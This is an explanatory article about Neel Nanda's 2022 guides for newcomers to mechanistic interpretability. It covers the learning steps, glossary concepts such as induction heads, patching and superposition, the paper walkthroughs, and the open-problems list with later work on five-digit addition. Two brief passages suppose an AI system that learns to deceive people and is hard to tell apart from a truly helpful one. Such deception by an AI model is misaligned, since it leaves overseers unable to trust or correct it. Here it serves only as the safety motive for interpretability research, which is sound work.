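# Neel Nanda's 2022 guides for new mechanistic interpretability researchers

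## Why Nanda wrote the guides, and the steps he set for beginners

Neel Nanda's 2022 guides are free teaching materials for people who want to enter mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a trained neural network into algorithms that a person can understand. Nanda wrote them while working independently, after leaving the AI company Anthropic. In early 2023, on AXRP, a podcast about research on the risks of AI, he compared the work to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file that a computer runs. Training produces a huge collection of numbers that does a job well, but no written explanation of how it does so.

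The three main pieces are a getting-started guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long glossary, and a list of 200 open problems. Nanda's blog page *Mechanistic Interpretability* dates the glossary to 21 December 2022 and *Concrete Steps* to 25 December; the problem list came out in instalments from 28 December. Nanda had published smaller pieces in October: his first video walkthrough of a paper on the 14th, an annotated reading list on the 18th, and a "barebones" guide to prerequisites on the 24th. On the forum LessWrong, *Concrete Steps* is the first post in Nanda's series *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

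### Transformers, features and circuits

Nearly all of this material concerns the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. A transformer predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that beginners often study). Each layer then reads the vector at every position, computes something and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this to the vector *x*:

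*x′* = *x* + attention(*x*), and then *x″* = *x′* + MLP(*x′*)

The running sum is called the residual stream. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda describes it as a space that many layers read from and write to. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at each position into a score for every possible next token.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. At every position, a head computes a query (what information to look for), a key (what information the position contains) and a value (the information to pass on). The head multiplies the query at the current position by the key at that position and each earlier one, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the stream. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. MLP layers hold about two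 thirds of a language model's parameters, according to the introduction to *200 Concrete Open Problems*, and researchers in 2022 understood very little of what went on in them.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is Python code". A circuit is a part of the model that carries out an understandable computation on features. Nanda admits in the glossary that both terms are fuzzy, and he teaches them mostly by example.

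The induction circuit comes up throughout Nanda's advice. Suppose a text contains the name "Neel Nanda" and later the word "Neel" again, and treat each name as one token. A head in an early layer copies information forward by one position, so the stream at "Nanda" also records that the previous token was "Neel". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Neel" attends to "Nanda" because the token before it was "Neel", and raises the score of "Nanda" as the next token. A single attention layer cannot do this, because it computes the key at each position without using information from neighbouring positions. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, an interview from September 2023, Nanda says he and his colleagues at Anthropic found induction heads in two-layer models, then in models of up to 13 billion parameters. He later found them in Chinchilla, a DeepMind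 model with 70 billion parameters.

### Nanda's reasons for writing

Nanda finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, nearly went into finance, and spent a year on internships at three AI safety organisations, none of which suited him. Then he got an offer to work at Anthropic under Chris Olah, who had founded mechanistic interpretability. He told The Inside View that he helped write *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which set out much of how the field describes attention heads, but that he became confident in his ability only after leaving Anthropic. Working alone, he reverse engineered a small transformer that had learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) and found that it did the sum by composing rotations around a circle. He joined DeepMind in early 2023, and 80,000 Hours introduces him as the head of Google DeepMind's mechanistic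 interpretability team.

So Nanda had learned the subject from the person best placed to teach it, and he knew that almost nobody else could do the same. The written material was a poor substitute, and in the glossary's introduction he complains that the field's jargon was scattered across papers that were well written but not designed as introductions. The field was also short of people. In the AXRP interview he counted three well-understood circuits in real language models and wanted at least twenty, so that researchers would have something to test their methods on. Even in September 2023, he estimated that the whole field had 30 to 50 people.

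Nanda's underlying concern was safety. He thought it might become hard to tell a truly helpful AI system from one that has learned to deceive, and that looking inside would be one way to find out. He told AXRP that the field might turn out to be "completely doomed", and that if he did harm, it would most likely be by helping companies build stronger models. He worried less about this when the work was on small models. He also said that the research was great fun, and that this mattered a good deal to him.

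His third reason was that he thought newcomers misjudged what research requires. In the barebones guide of October 2022, Nanda and his co-author Jess Smith, who also helped draft the problem list, argue that people "wildly overestimate" the core skills they need. They offer no data, and the claim seems to come from talking to people who wanted to change fields. The introduction to the *200 Concrete Open Problems* describes two opposite errors. Some newcomers think they must master a long list of skills before trying any research. Others expect research to be easy and conclude, the first time they get stuck, that they have no talent for it. Nanda argues that beginners need little preparation to start, though learning to do research well takes years, so they should pick a problem early and be content if all they do is learn something.

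The barebones guide is short, though a reader without a technical degree may not find it so bare. It asks for:

- linear algebra, to the point where the reader thinks of a matrix as a map between spaces and knows what a change of basis is;
- the basics of probability, and enough calculus to see that backpropagation, the method for training networks, is the chain rule applied many times over;
- Python and the machine learning library PyTorch, with a linear regression running on a GPU as a suggested goal;
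- a thorough knowledge of the transformer.

Nanda and Smith say the biggest difference between mechanistic interpretability and ordinary machine learning is probably that researchers need to know the model's parts, whereas in ordinary machine learning they can often treat it as a black box.

A reader asked why Nanda and Smith's guide singles out orthonormal changes of basis, which amount to rotations and reflections. The reply in the comments shows how linear algebra helps a researcher tell which ways of redescribing a model's internal values are harmless. When a layer reads a feature from the residual stream, it roughly takes the stream's component in one direction. If the stream is *x* and the feature's direction is *d*, the layer reads off the product *x · d*. Rotating both leaves the product unchanged, but stretching the space unevenly generally changes it.

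The guide's main exercise changed over time. In an earlier version, Nanda and Smith called coding and training one's own tiny GPT-2 a "good (but hard)" test of understanding. When a reader reported that the links to the supporting code no longer worked, Nanda replied that he had since made his own transformer tutorial, with a template notebook to fill in and tests that check the code. This exercise is much easier, because the notebook divides the job into parts and the learner finds out at once which part is wrong.

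### The four steps

*Concrete Steps* picks up where the barebones guide stops. Nanda said on AXRP that its purpose was to take someone who is excited but knows nothing about the field to the point of attempting original research. The post mostly links to resources he made himself. He apologizes for this at the start, saying he feels "somewhat bad about this", and explains that few people were making teaching materials for so young a field. That is a fair reason, but it still meant that a beginner who followed the guide learned the subject through Nanda's own library, videos, glossary and list of problems.

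Nanda kept revising the text after 2022, so some of it was not in the original. It mentions LLaMA 7B, which Meta released in February 2023, and describes its section on fundamentals as largely an annotated guide to tutorials by Callum McDougall. Neither the model nor the tutorials appear in Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, the condensed version he wrote for a weekend hackathon in January 2023. That guide's closest equivalent to the later tutorials is a demonstration notebook for his software.

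Each of the four steps has a test of success, and a reader who can already pass the test may skip the step.

The first step is general machine learning. The test is to write and train an MLP in PyTorch that solves MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The network takes in an image's 784 pixel values and produces ten scores, one for each digit. The code compares the scores with the right answer, uses backpropagation to work out how each weight contributed to the error, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats this over thousands of images. Nanda set the bar low because many specialities within machine learning are irrelevant to interpretability, and he tells readers in doubt to move on and come back when they notice a gap. His one firm technical demand is to use einops and einsum, tools that make the programmer spell out which axes of an array to combine. A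 transformer's internal values have separate axes for position, head and dimension, and code that combines the wrong pair can run without an error and return meaningless results.

The next step is to learn how the transformer works, and the test is to write GPT-2 in the template notebook without copying and pasting. Nanda wants the learner to know what every parameter and intermediate value means, and to develop a sense of which algorithms the architecture can carry out. Someone who has written the attention code can see, for example, why an induction circuit needs more than one layer. Nanda suggests the first half of *A Mathematical Framework* for those who want more.

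The third step is tooling, which mainly means TransformerLens, Nanda's software library for GPT-style models. Most machine learning software makes it awkward to see what happens inside a model as it runs. With TransformerLens, a learner can load a pretrained model, save its internal values during a run, and plot them. The learner can also replace a value at a chosen point and let the remaining layers continue from the altered version. Setting a value to zero shows how much the answer depends on it. Copying in the value from a run on a different text, called activation patching, shows whether that value carries information that differs between the two texts.

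The test in the current text is to work through the tutorial, compare one's work with the answers and understand 80% of the solutions. This test refers to McDougall's tutorials, so Nanda probably added it in this form after 2022. But the library was used for teaching from early on. Nanda told the hackathon's participants to copy his demonstration notebook, adapt pieces of it and avoid any technical set-up. *Getting Started*, a page of the library's documentation, links to the same GPT-2 tutorial and template for people new to transformers.

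The last step, which is optional, is to read the glossary and follow the gist of most of it. More exactly, the goal is for a beginner to look down the table of contents and, for 80% of the sections, have a rough idea of what the section covers, why it might matter, and what they would go back to it for.

The post gives no time estimates for the steps. When a reader asked for some, Nanda guessed in a comment at 10–40 hours for the machine learning, 10–20 for the transformer, 10–20 for the tooling and 5–20 for the concepts. The total is 35 to 100 hours, or about one to two and a half weeks of full-time work. He said he was extremely uncertain and preferred to leave the figures out of the post, because someone who thinks a step "should" take under 20 hours will feel bad if doing it properly takes 60. He asked the reader to report back on how long it really took. These are an expert's guesses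 about beginners, and a reader who lacks the linear algebra or has never programmed would very likely need more than 100 hours.

### Three routes into research

Nanda offers three ways to continue after the fundamentals. He tells readers to choose whichever appeals to them and, if they are stuck for several weeks, to switch to another for a few days.

By default, Nanda has beginners explore a paper and build on it. They load the model the paper studied and check the claims as they read. He suggests they ask how they could use the technique to tell a true belief about the model from a false one, where the technique would break, and which results look cherry-picked. A natural first extension is to see whether the findings hold in another model.

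The second route is to take a problem from his list of 200. He warns that this is the least gentle of the three routes and that beginners should aim to learn and have fun, since important original research is very hard without a mentor. A reader who cannot choose might try five favourites for a day or two each. Beginners are bad at judging what will be easy, he writes, so they should start with something that looks too easy.

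The third step is to read around the field. Nanda prefers understanding a few papers deeply to skimming many, and he wants the reader to produce something from each favourite, such as a blog post, a talk to friends or a notebook that reproduces the main claims.

All three involve programming, and Nanda's best-known rule is that a learner should spend at least a third of the time writing code and playing with models, because experiments are fast. Training a large network can take weeks, but an experiment on the inside of a small trained one takes minutes, so a learner can find out that an idea is wrong without losing much time. For the same reason, he sees no sharp line between studying a paper and doing research. Beginners who spend weeks on elaborate infrastructure or a polished proposal lose the benefit of this quick feedback.

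The same argument supports starting with small models, from a single layer to about two billion parameters. Models up to the size of GPT-2 Medium run in a free online notebook. Models too big for one GPU create engineering problems, and beginners learn nothing about interpretability from solving them.

It is less clear whether small models teach much about large ones. Induction heads are the best evidence that they can. But Nanda conceded on AXRP that the field's successes might be cherry-picked, and that the evidence at the time didn't rule out a level of difficulty beyond which the methods fail. He also warned the hackathon's participants that it is easy to find something striking in a toy model (one trained purely for study) that has no bearing on real models. His advice therefore makes most sense as advice about learning, since a beginner gets more practice per week on a small model even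 if the results reveal little about large ones.

### Missing the simple explanation

Nanda's other main rule is that researchers should try to disprove their own hypotheses. The most common mistake he sees junior researchers make is coming up with an elaborate explanation for some behaviour and overlooking a simple one.

A model can predict "Nanda" after "Neel" without having stored any facts about Neel Nanda. If a beginner gives it a few paragraphs that mention his full name and cut off after a final "Neel", an induction head would predict "Nanda" from the earlier mentions. A beginner who overlooks this might start looking for where the model stores its knowledge of him. To help separate the two explanations, the beginner can remove the earlier mentions of the surname and see whether the prediction survives, or replace the names with random tokens and keep the repetition. Nanda told The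 Inside View that models continue repeated sequences even when the text is completely random, so the correct prediction on the original text is not evidence that the model has stored facts about him.

The guide names four simple patterns to rule out before trying anything cleverer, all of which appear in the tiny models in *A Mathematical Framework*. In a bigram, the current token alone suggests the next one, as "Barack" suggests "Obama". A skip trigram also uses an earlier token, so that "keep" followed some words later by "in" suggests "mind". Copying raises the score of tokens that have already appeared, and the fourth pattern is induction. An experiment that confirms a beginner's theory will not expose any of these patterns, because the theory and the simple pattern predict the same result. Nanda therefore tells people to make many small changes to the prompt and look for the ones that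 break the behaviour.

Experienced researchers can miss the simple explanation too. One team trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and looked inside it for a representation of the board. A linear probe, which searches for a single direction corresponding to "this square is black", did not work, so they trained more complicated, nonlinear probes and concluded that the model did represent the board. The model plays both sides, and when Nanda used a linear probe to test whether a square held the current player's colour or the opponent's, it worked. The team was right that the model tracked the board, but the representation had seemed complicated only because they described it in terms of black and white.

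Nanda does not want beginners to be rigorous from the first day. He told The Inside View that his most productive way of working has been to plot things and follow his curiosity in a system he does not yet understand, and that testing comes once there is a hypothesis. The guide therefore permits crude methods for finding ideas. Several crude methods that agree can even be fairly strong evidence, provided they do not all share the same flaw.

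## The glossary and the video walkthroughs

In his guide, Nanda tells beginners only to skim the glossary. It is meant both for looking up unfamiliar terms while reading a paper and for newcomers to read from the top as an overview of the field. Nanda writes that he wanted to reduce "research debt", the extra work newcomers face when researchers explain their ideas badly.

The glossary starts with the concepts of interpretability, then covers machine learning, transformers, the known circuits in language models, techniques, software tools and models worth knowing. This order suits looking things up better than reading through, because a newcomer who starts at the top reaches superposition well before Nanda defines a neuron. He also attaches long asides to short definitions. He defines softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, in one line, then adds a "massive tangent"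 that ends at Bayes' theorem. He tells readers to skip whatever confuses or bores them.

Many of the asides are opinions. Nanda calls GPT-2's use of the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them "wildly unprincipled", and he doubts a metric from a paper he co-wrote. He warns readers "Don't trust me on these" when discussing methods for compressing high-dimensional data.

### How the induction circuit works

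Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, with each name a single token. The outline is the same as for "Neel Nanda", but in the glossary Nanda splits each attention head into two separate jobs, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues did in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). One job is to choose which earlier position to copy from, and the other is to determine what to copy. Let *d* be the residual stream at the current position and *s* the stream at an earlier one. With Q, K, V and O as matrices fixed in training, and leaving out some details:

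attention score = (*d*Q) · (*s*K)

information copied = *s*VO

The current position, *d*, appears only in the first line. It affects where the head copies from but has no effect on what the head copies from there. The induction circuit uses both jobs of two heads:

1. In an earlier layer, the previous-token head at "Potter" attends to the position just before it. This depends only on position and would happen with any two words.
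2. That head copies the identity of the token it finds there, so the stream at "Potter" now also contains "the token before me is Harry".
3. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Harry" has a query that matches any position marked "the token before me is Harry". It therefore attends to "Potter".
4. The induction head copies the identity of "Potter" and raises its score as the next token.

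A one-layer model has no earlier head to mark "Potter" as following "Harry", so the attention score between the second "Harry" and "Potter" would be the same if the earlier text had said "Beatrix Potter". In a deeper model, the two heads need not be in neighbouring layers, because the residual stream carries the mark forward.

A model can produce the same behaviour in another way. One head, at the second "Harry", finds the first "Harry" and copies its position. Another head then attends to the position right after it. Nanda calls this pointer arithmetic, after the programming technique of storing the address of a piece of data. So a researcher who sees a model continue repeated text cannot yet tell which circuit is responsible.

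Nanda considers induction "pretty conclusive proof" that neural networks are more than collections of statistical correlations, though he allows that someone might still call it pattern matching. His best evidence is that induction works on repeated random tokens, where a model couldn't use statistics about the training text to predict the next token.

### Measuring a choice between two names

The other long example in the glossary is a grammatical task called indirect object identification. Given "John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", a model should predict "Mary". To study how it does this, a researcher needs to measure how much more strongly the model predicts "Mary" than "John".

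Nanda recommends the logit difference. Logits are the scores a model gives to every possible next token before softmax turns them into probabilities. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the logarithm of a probability is:

log *p*(Mary) = logit(Mary) − *C*

log *p*(John) = logit(John) − *C*

*C* is the logarithm of the total, and it is the same for every token. Subtracting one line from the other cancels it, so the difference in logits equals the difference in log probabilities.

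A made-up model with a vocabulary of only three tokens might give "Mary" a logit of 5, "John" 3 and "the" 4. The probabilities are then about 67%, 9% and 24%. The log probabilities of the two names are −0.41 and −2.41, which differ by 2, just as the logits do. If one part of the model detects that a name should come next and adds 2 to the logits of both names, the probability of "Mary" rises to 84%, but the logit difference is still 2 and the model is no better at choosing between Mary and John.

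This makes it a good measure for activation patching, which goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the sentence above, the clean run, and save its internal values.
2. Run it on "John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to". This is the corrupted run, and the right answer is now "John".
3. Run the second sentence again, but replace one internal value with the saved value from the clean run and let the later layers continue from there.
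4. Measure how far the logit difference between Mary and John has moved towards its clean value.

With invented numbers again, suppose the difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and that patching one head's output brings it to 1.5. The patch restored 4.5 of the 6 points, or 75%, so that head's output carries much of the information about who is giving the bag. A head that only signals that a name should come next would have nearly the same output in both runs, so patching it would barely change the difference. Nanda advises using two prompts with the same number of tokens, so that the positions line up.

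Direct logit attribution takes less compute than patching because it needs only one run of the model. The final residual stream is a sum of the outputs of all the heads and layers, and the step from stream to logits is almost linear, so the logit difference is roughly a sum too. Each component's share of it is the dot product of its output with a single direction, "Mary minus John". But this method finds only components that affect the logits directly, at the end of a circuit, while patching can also find a head in the middle that works by changing what later heads do.

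### The circuit for choosing "Mary"

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues used patching and a refinement of it to trace this task through GPT-2 Small. They found a circuit of 26 heads, out of the model's 144. It works by elimination:

- Some heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before.
- Other heads carry this information to the final position, where it stops the next group from attending to "John".
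- "Name mover" heads, which would otherwise attend to every name, attend to the one that is left and copy it.

Nanda had expected the model simply to boost the correct name. The odder findings were that some heads consistently push towards the wrong name, and that others, the backup name movers, do little until a researcher deletes a main name mover and then take over much of its work.

The backups are a problem for ablation, which means deleting a component to see whether performance drops. A researcher who deletes a name mover and sees only a small drop might conclude that the head hardly matters. Nanda suspected the backups came from GPT-2's training, which switched off parts of the model at random, but he had heard of similar heads in a model trained without this.

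He also uses the circuit to explain what he counts as strong evidence. He thinks the best evidence comes from reading an algorithm off the model's weights, as researchers did for the induction circuit in small models. Interventions such as patching are less rigorous, but they take less work and cope better with messy real models. Wang and colleagues' experiments reliably show that something in the output of certain heads steers the name movers away from "John", but they give much weaker evidence of what that something is. Nanda agrees with the criticism that the task was unusually easy to study, but still rates the paper highly because so few circuits in real models had been worked out.

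### Superposition

A model is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. GPT-2 Small has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 768 dimensions in its residual stream, so Nanda thinks the model almost has to be in superposition. With more features than dimensions, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up some of another.

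In the simplest case, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. The model stores the number *h* = *a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two features. It can recover *a* by setting negative values of *h* to zero, and *b* by doing the same to −*h*. If only *a* is present, with strength 1, the results are 1 and 0, which is correct. If both are present with strength 1, *h* is 0 and the model recovers neither.

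How often this arrangement fails depends on how rare the features are. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, then exactly one is present about 2% of the time (2 × 0.01 × 0.99) and both are present 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01), so the arrangement works almost 200 times as often as it fails. If each feature were present half the time, it would work only twice as often as it failed.

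The arithmetic of superposition comes from toy models, and Nanda calls it "extremely unclear" whether their neat geometric arrangements occur in language models at all. If any of them does, he guesses it will be the opposed pair. He also draws his own distinction between storing features in superposition, as the residual stream does, and computing with them, as MLP neurons may do. He expects computing to be messier, since a neuron that responds to several features changes its output when any of them changes, but he says he has no idea whether models really find it harder.

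### The paper walkthroughs

Two of Nanda's videos teach the transformer itself. Nanda lists "What is a Transformer?" at one hour and a tutorial on coding GPT-2 from scratch at an hour and a half, with another two to eight hours for the learner to fill in the template notebook. Both were available by the end of January 2023. The other recordings are about papers and research, and Nanda gives their dates on his blog:

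| Date | Recording | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2022 | *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | Nanda alone, three hours |
| 1 November 2022 | Whether a transformer can work out positions | Live research |
| 7 November 2022 | *Interpretability in the Wild* | With three of the paper's authors, in two parts |
| 22 November 2022 | *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* | With Charles Frye, first of two parts |
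| 27 December 2022 | *Toy Models of Superposition* | Paper walkthrough |
| 4 February 2023 | Memorization in GPT-2 Small | Project advising call |
| 12 March 2023 | Reverse engineering modular addition | Replication of a paper's results |

Nanda got the idea from Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher who had filmed himself reading and playing with an interactive paper. Nanda told The Inside View that he made the first walkthrough without preparation, in a call booth at a co-working space, and talked until three in the morning while drawing diagrams on his laptop's trackpad. He thought it had about 5,000 views by September 2023, but he wasn't sure.

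*A Mathematical Framework* is long and dense, and Nanda was one of its main authors. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, he says which parts he considers underrated or a waste of time, and which he expects to hold up when others repeat the work. He stresses that his co-authors might disagree with any of these judgments. Authors rarely include such judgments in a paper, and a beginner has no way of working them out. One viewer, a master's student who had tried the paper before with little success, found it most useful to learn which pieces of the mathematics he could ignore. Another still had trouble with the part on induction heads and wanted more examples.

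He read the second Anthropic paper, on induction heads, aloud with Charles Frye of Full-Stack Deep Learning. The paper's main finding is that induction heads form during a short period of training when the model's error falls unusually fast, and that they account for much of a model's ability to use text from far back in its input. Nanda says in *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* that he pitched the discussion at people who had not read the paper, though they would get more from it if they already understood transformers. The first part of the walkthrough covers only some of the paper.

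In the video on the John and Mary circuit paper, co-authors Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien spend about an hour on the main ideas, then read through the technical details in a second part. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda also listed follow-up questions, some of them from Conmy and Variengien. Conmy suggested studying the same task in GPT-Neo, a model of the same size which, he noted, does it by combining MLP layers. If he was right, the 26-head circuit is specific to GPT-2 Small and perhaps its close relatives, so a beginner can't expect to find it in every language model.

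Nanda later moved towards interviews, mainly because he put off recording alone but reliably turned up when he had arranged to meet someone. He considered making the videos a better use of effort than writing papers.

### Watching research go wrong

*Real-Time Research Recording* (Nanda, 2022), dated 1 November 2022, shows research that had no result yet. Nanda asked whether a small transformer could work out the order of tokens without positional embeddings, the vectors that normally encode each token's position. He trained one to predict the previous token, which requires information about token order, and found that two layers were enough.

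The model can do this because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives all of it to one token at the first position, half to each of two tokens at the second, and a third to each of three at the third. Later layers can use the size of these weights to determine how far into the text a token is.

A paper would report this in a paragraph or two. In the video, Nanda also has to decide how to train the model and how to turn a vague question into an experiment, and he spends 15 minutes trying to find out why the training error keeps jumping. A beginner would not learn from the published result that an expert can get stuck like this. A viewer later suggested that the cause was the code for the learning rate, which seemed to use a maximum where it needed a minimum. The learning rate controls how much the weights change at each step,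 and with this mistake it would stay level for the first 100 steps and then keep rising, instead of rising first and then levelling off.

Viewers could also compare their own habits with Nanda's. One realized that he had been multiplying matrices and plotting the results with no theory of what the network might be doing, so he didn't know what to do with an interesting plot. A group of five paused the video to predict what would happen next, which is probably a better exercise than watching it straight through.

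The recording is still tidier than most research. Nanda chose a small question that suited the format, and he admits he would not have published the video if it had turned out too messy. The finding was also not new. Viewers pointed him to an earlier paper he had not seen, which had found the same effect in several architectures.

### What has aged

The glossary's list of models dates from 2022. It runs from GPT-2 to OPT, a family from Meta with up to 175 billion parameters. Nanda warns that his library will struggle with a 20-billion-parameter model because the library cannot split a model across several GPUs. GPT-2 is also the standard example of a transformer. It adds position information to the residual stream, which pointer arithmetic requires, whereas most newer open models use rotary embeddings, which affect only the attention scores. Nanda explains rotary embeddings too, though he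 says he hates them.

The largest gap in techniques concerns superposition. In 2022 Nanda gave a section to SoLU, Anthropic's change to the MLP layer, which was intended to make each neuron represent a single feature. He already doubted that it helped much. From 2023 many researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split a model's internal values into many features, few of which are active at once. The glossary has no entry for them, only one line on sparse coding, the branch of mathematics they come from.

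Activation patching gained a faster version within weeks. Testing every MLP neuron in GPT-2 Small one at a time, at a single position, takes 36,864 patched runs. In February 2023 Nanda published a write-up of attribution patching, which he had worked on at Anthropic a year earlier. It uses gradients, the same quantities that guide training, to estimate the effect of every patch at once:

estimated effect = (clean value − corrupted value) × gradient

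The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line as the value changes, so it can be badly wrong for large changes.

Nanda defines chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, only as "a prompting technique". Developers now train leading models to reason this way, so part of the computation passes through text the model has written. Patching one value while the model predicts one token therefore captures less of the computation.

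The field has also become too large for one person to survey. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has more than twenty authors, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT, Harvard and elsewhere. Nanda is one of them, and so is Conmy, who explained the John and Mary circuit in the 2022 video.

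## The list of 200 open problems and what came of it

Taking a problem from Nanda's list is one of the three routes into research that he offers beginners. He had been telling people that mechanistic interpretability was so young that plenty of easy, valuable work was left, and he also wrote the list to back up this claim by trying to name that work.

After an introduction, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has nine posts, one for each category of problem. A post starts with Nanda's reasons for caring about the area, and he thinks someone could read only these openings and still get a good overview of the field. Then come tips, resources and the problems themselves. He stars the ones that excite him, which he admits is purely a matter of taste, and grades each for difficulty:

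- **A:** a good beginner problem, which might take a few days to two weeks after some preparation.
- **B:** within a beginner's reach, but a substantial project of at least several weeks.
- **C:** harder or vaguer, and big enough to fill a two- to three-month internship.
- **D:** exciting and ambitious, but only a rough idea, so the researcher has to plan the project first.

Many problems have a difficulty range, such as B–C, because they have an easy version and a hard one. Nanda calls his time estimates very rough guesses.

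The list contains more than the 200 problems given in its title. A Coda document that volunteers use to track the problems has 339 numbered entries, though some are sub-questions and a few are only invitations for readers to find a problem of their own.

| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 |
| Models trained on algorithmic tasks | 33 |
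| Superposition | 45 |
| How models change during training | 38 |
| Techniques, tools and automation | 59 |
| Image models | 18 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 |
| Features in language models | 63 |

In the first category, Nanda asks what a three-layer language model can do that a two-layer one cannot, since induction heads first appeared at two layers. Under techniques, he asks whether other kinds of head have backups like the ones in the John and Mary circuit. The image problems include searching for more families of neurons like the known one that detects curves at different angles. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, Nanda wants to know why a tiny model learned to cut down trees faster than they grow back, and whether a researcher could have predicted this from the weights.

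### The puzzle of five-digit addition

Nanda uses five-digit addition as an example twice in his introduction, once as a model to reverse engineer and once as a puzzle about training. The puzzle came from his 2022 work with Tom Lieberum. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers, which gives an answer of up to six digits, and found that the error on each digit fell suddenly at a different time, in what they called a phase change. A model for 15-digit addition had 16 phase changes. Their order varied between training runs, though those for the first two tokens of the answer tended to come first.

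Three problems on the list are based on this. Problem 3.8, graded B, is to reverse engineer a model that does five-digit addition or subtraction. Problem 5.1, also graded B, is to explain why each digit has its own phase change, and 5.2, graded C, is to explain why the phase changes come in the order they do.

Nanda suspected that a big model's error falls smoothly only because it is the average of many small phase changes, one for each circuit. This mattered to him because, if he was right, studying circuits might help researchers predict when a model will suddenly gain an ability, including an unwelcome one such as deception. In *200 COP in MI: Analysing Training Dynamics* ("COP" stands for "concrete open problems"), he lists this suspicion as a D problem. He also warns that a phase change can result partly from the choice of measure. Accuracy counts an answer as right or wrong, so it jumps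 more sharply than a measure that also accounts for the model's confidence.

Philip Quirke took up the puzzle at a hackathon in 2023. Quirke (2023), in *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, proposed that the model learns addition as a set of small tasks. In each column, it has to work out three things:

- the sum of the two digits without any carry, so that 7 and 6 give 3;
- whether the digits add up to 10 or more, which sends a carry to the next column;
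- whether they add up to exactly 9, in which case the column passes on any carry it receives.

Two random digits add up to 10 or more 45% of the time and to exactly 9 another 10% of the time. A column that adds up to 9 passes on a carry only if it receives one, which happens about half the time, so these cases make up about 5% of all columns. A model that ignores carries therefore gets roughly half the digits right. Handling ordinary carries adds about 45 percentage points, and handling carries through nines adds the last 5. Quirke expected the model to learn simple addition first, because it helps most and depends on nothing else. But he ran no experiments, because he lacked time and knew little about neural networks or TransformerLens.

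Quirke and Barez (2023) ran the experiments in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*. They trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so it could not have answered the rest from memory. Each experiment took a few minutes on a single GPU in an online notebook. The model learned each digit largely independently of the others, and within a digit it learned simple addition before ordinary carries, as Quirke had predicted.

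To find out where the model did the sum, they replaced its internal values at one token position after another with average values. Nothing it computed before the equals sign mattered. Once it has seen the whole question, the model works from left to right and computes each digit one token before it has to output it. If *x* and *y* are the two digits in column *i*, counting from the right, its method for most columns is roughly:

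answer digit = (*x*ᵢ + *y*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ₋₁ + *n*ᵢ₋₁ × *c*ᵢ₋₂) mod 10

Here *c* is 1 if a column's digits add up to 10 or more, and *n* is 1 if they add up to exactly 9; otherwise each is 0. "Mod 10" means keeping only the last digit of the result.

One head adds the two digits in column *i*, another checks the column to its right for a carry or a nine, and the last checks the column beyond that for a carry. Averaging out the head that adds the digits raised the error on questions without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while averaging out either of the others raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez believe that the MLP then looks up the answer in a memorised table of 60 combinations (ten possible sums, three states of the next column and two of the one after), but they did not test this.

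To find the carry into a column, the formula uses only the two columns to its right. That is enough for 45 + 55, because the units produce a carry, the tens add up to 9 and pass it on, and the answer is 100. For 445 + 555, the carry has to pass through two nines to reach the thousands. This takes three columns, so the formula misses the carry and gives 0000 instead of 1000. Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that the model would fail on questions like this, and it did when they tested it.

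### How much of the puzzle they solved

Quirke and Barez's account is a good answer to problem 3.8 for addition. Nanda had also asked whether the method resembled the rotations he found in modular addition, but they describe one that uses carries and a lookup table. They did not work out how the model computes the leading digits, which it learns faster than the middle ones.

Their answer to problem 5.1 is partial. The digits have separate phase changes because the model learns a separate calculation for each, but this does not explain why it learns each calculation suddenly.

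A second paper, Quirke and Barez's *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), dealt with the long carries. They trained models with two or three layers and added more of the hard cases to the training data. After less than an hour of training, most of these models got more than 99.999% of answers right on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. To get the first digit right, a model has to work out every carry before it outputs anything. A column that adds up to 10 or more always sends a carry, and one that adds up to 8 or less never does, but a 9 depends on the columns to its right, possibly all the way to the units. Quirke and Barez intervened on representative models and confirmed that the models perform this step.

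They compared 46 models that differed in starting weights, depth, number of digits and operation, and found that the accurate ones had the same basic circuit. In models trained on both addition and subtraction, some components handled both operations. This is relevant to another of Nanda's problems, 3.11, on whether a model trained on several tasks learns the same circuits as models trained on one task each.

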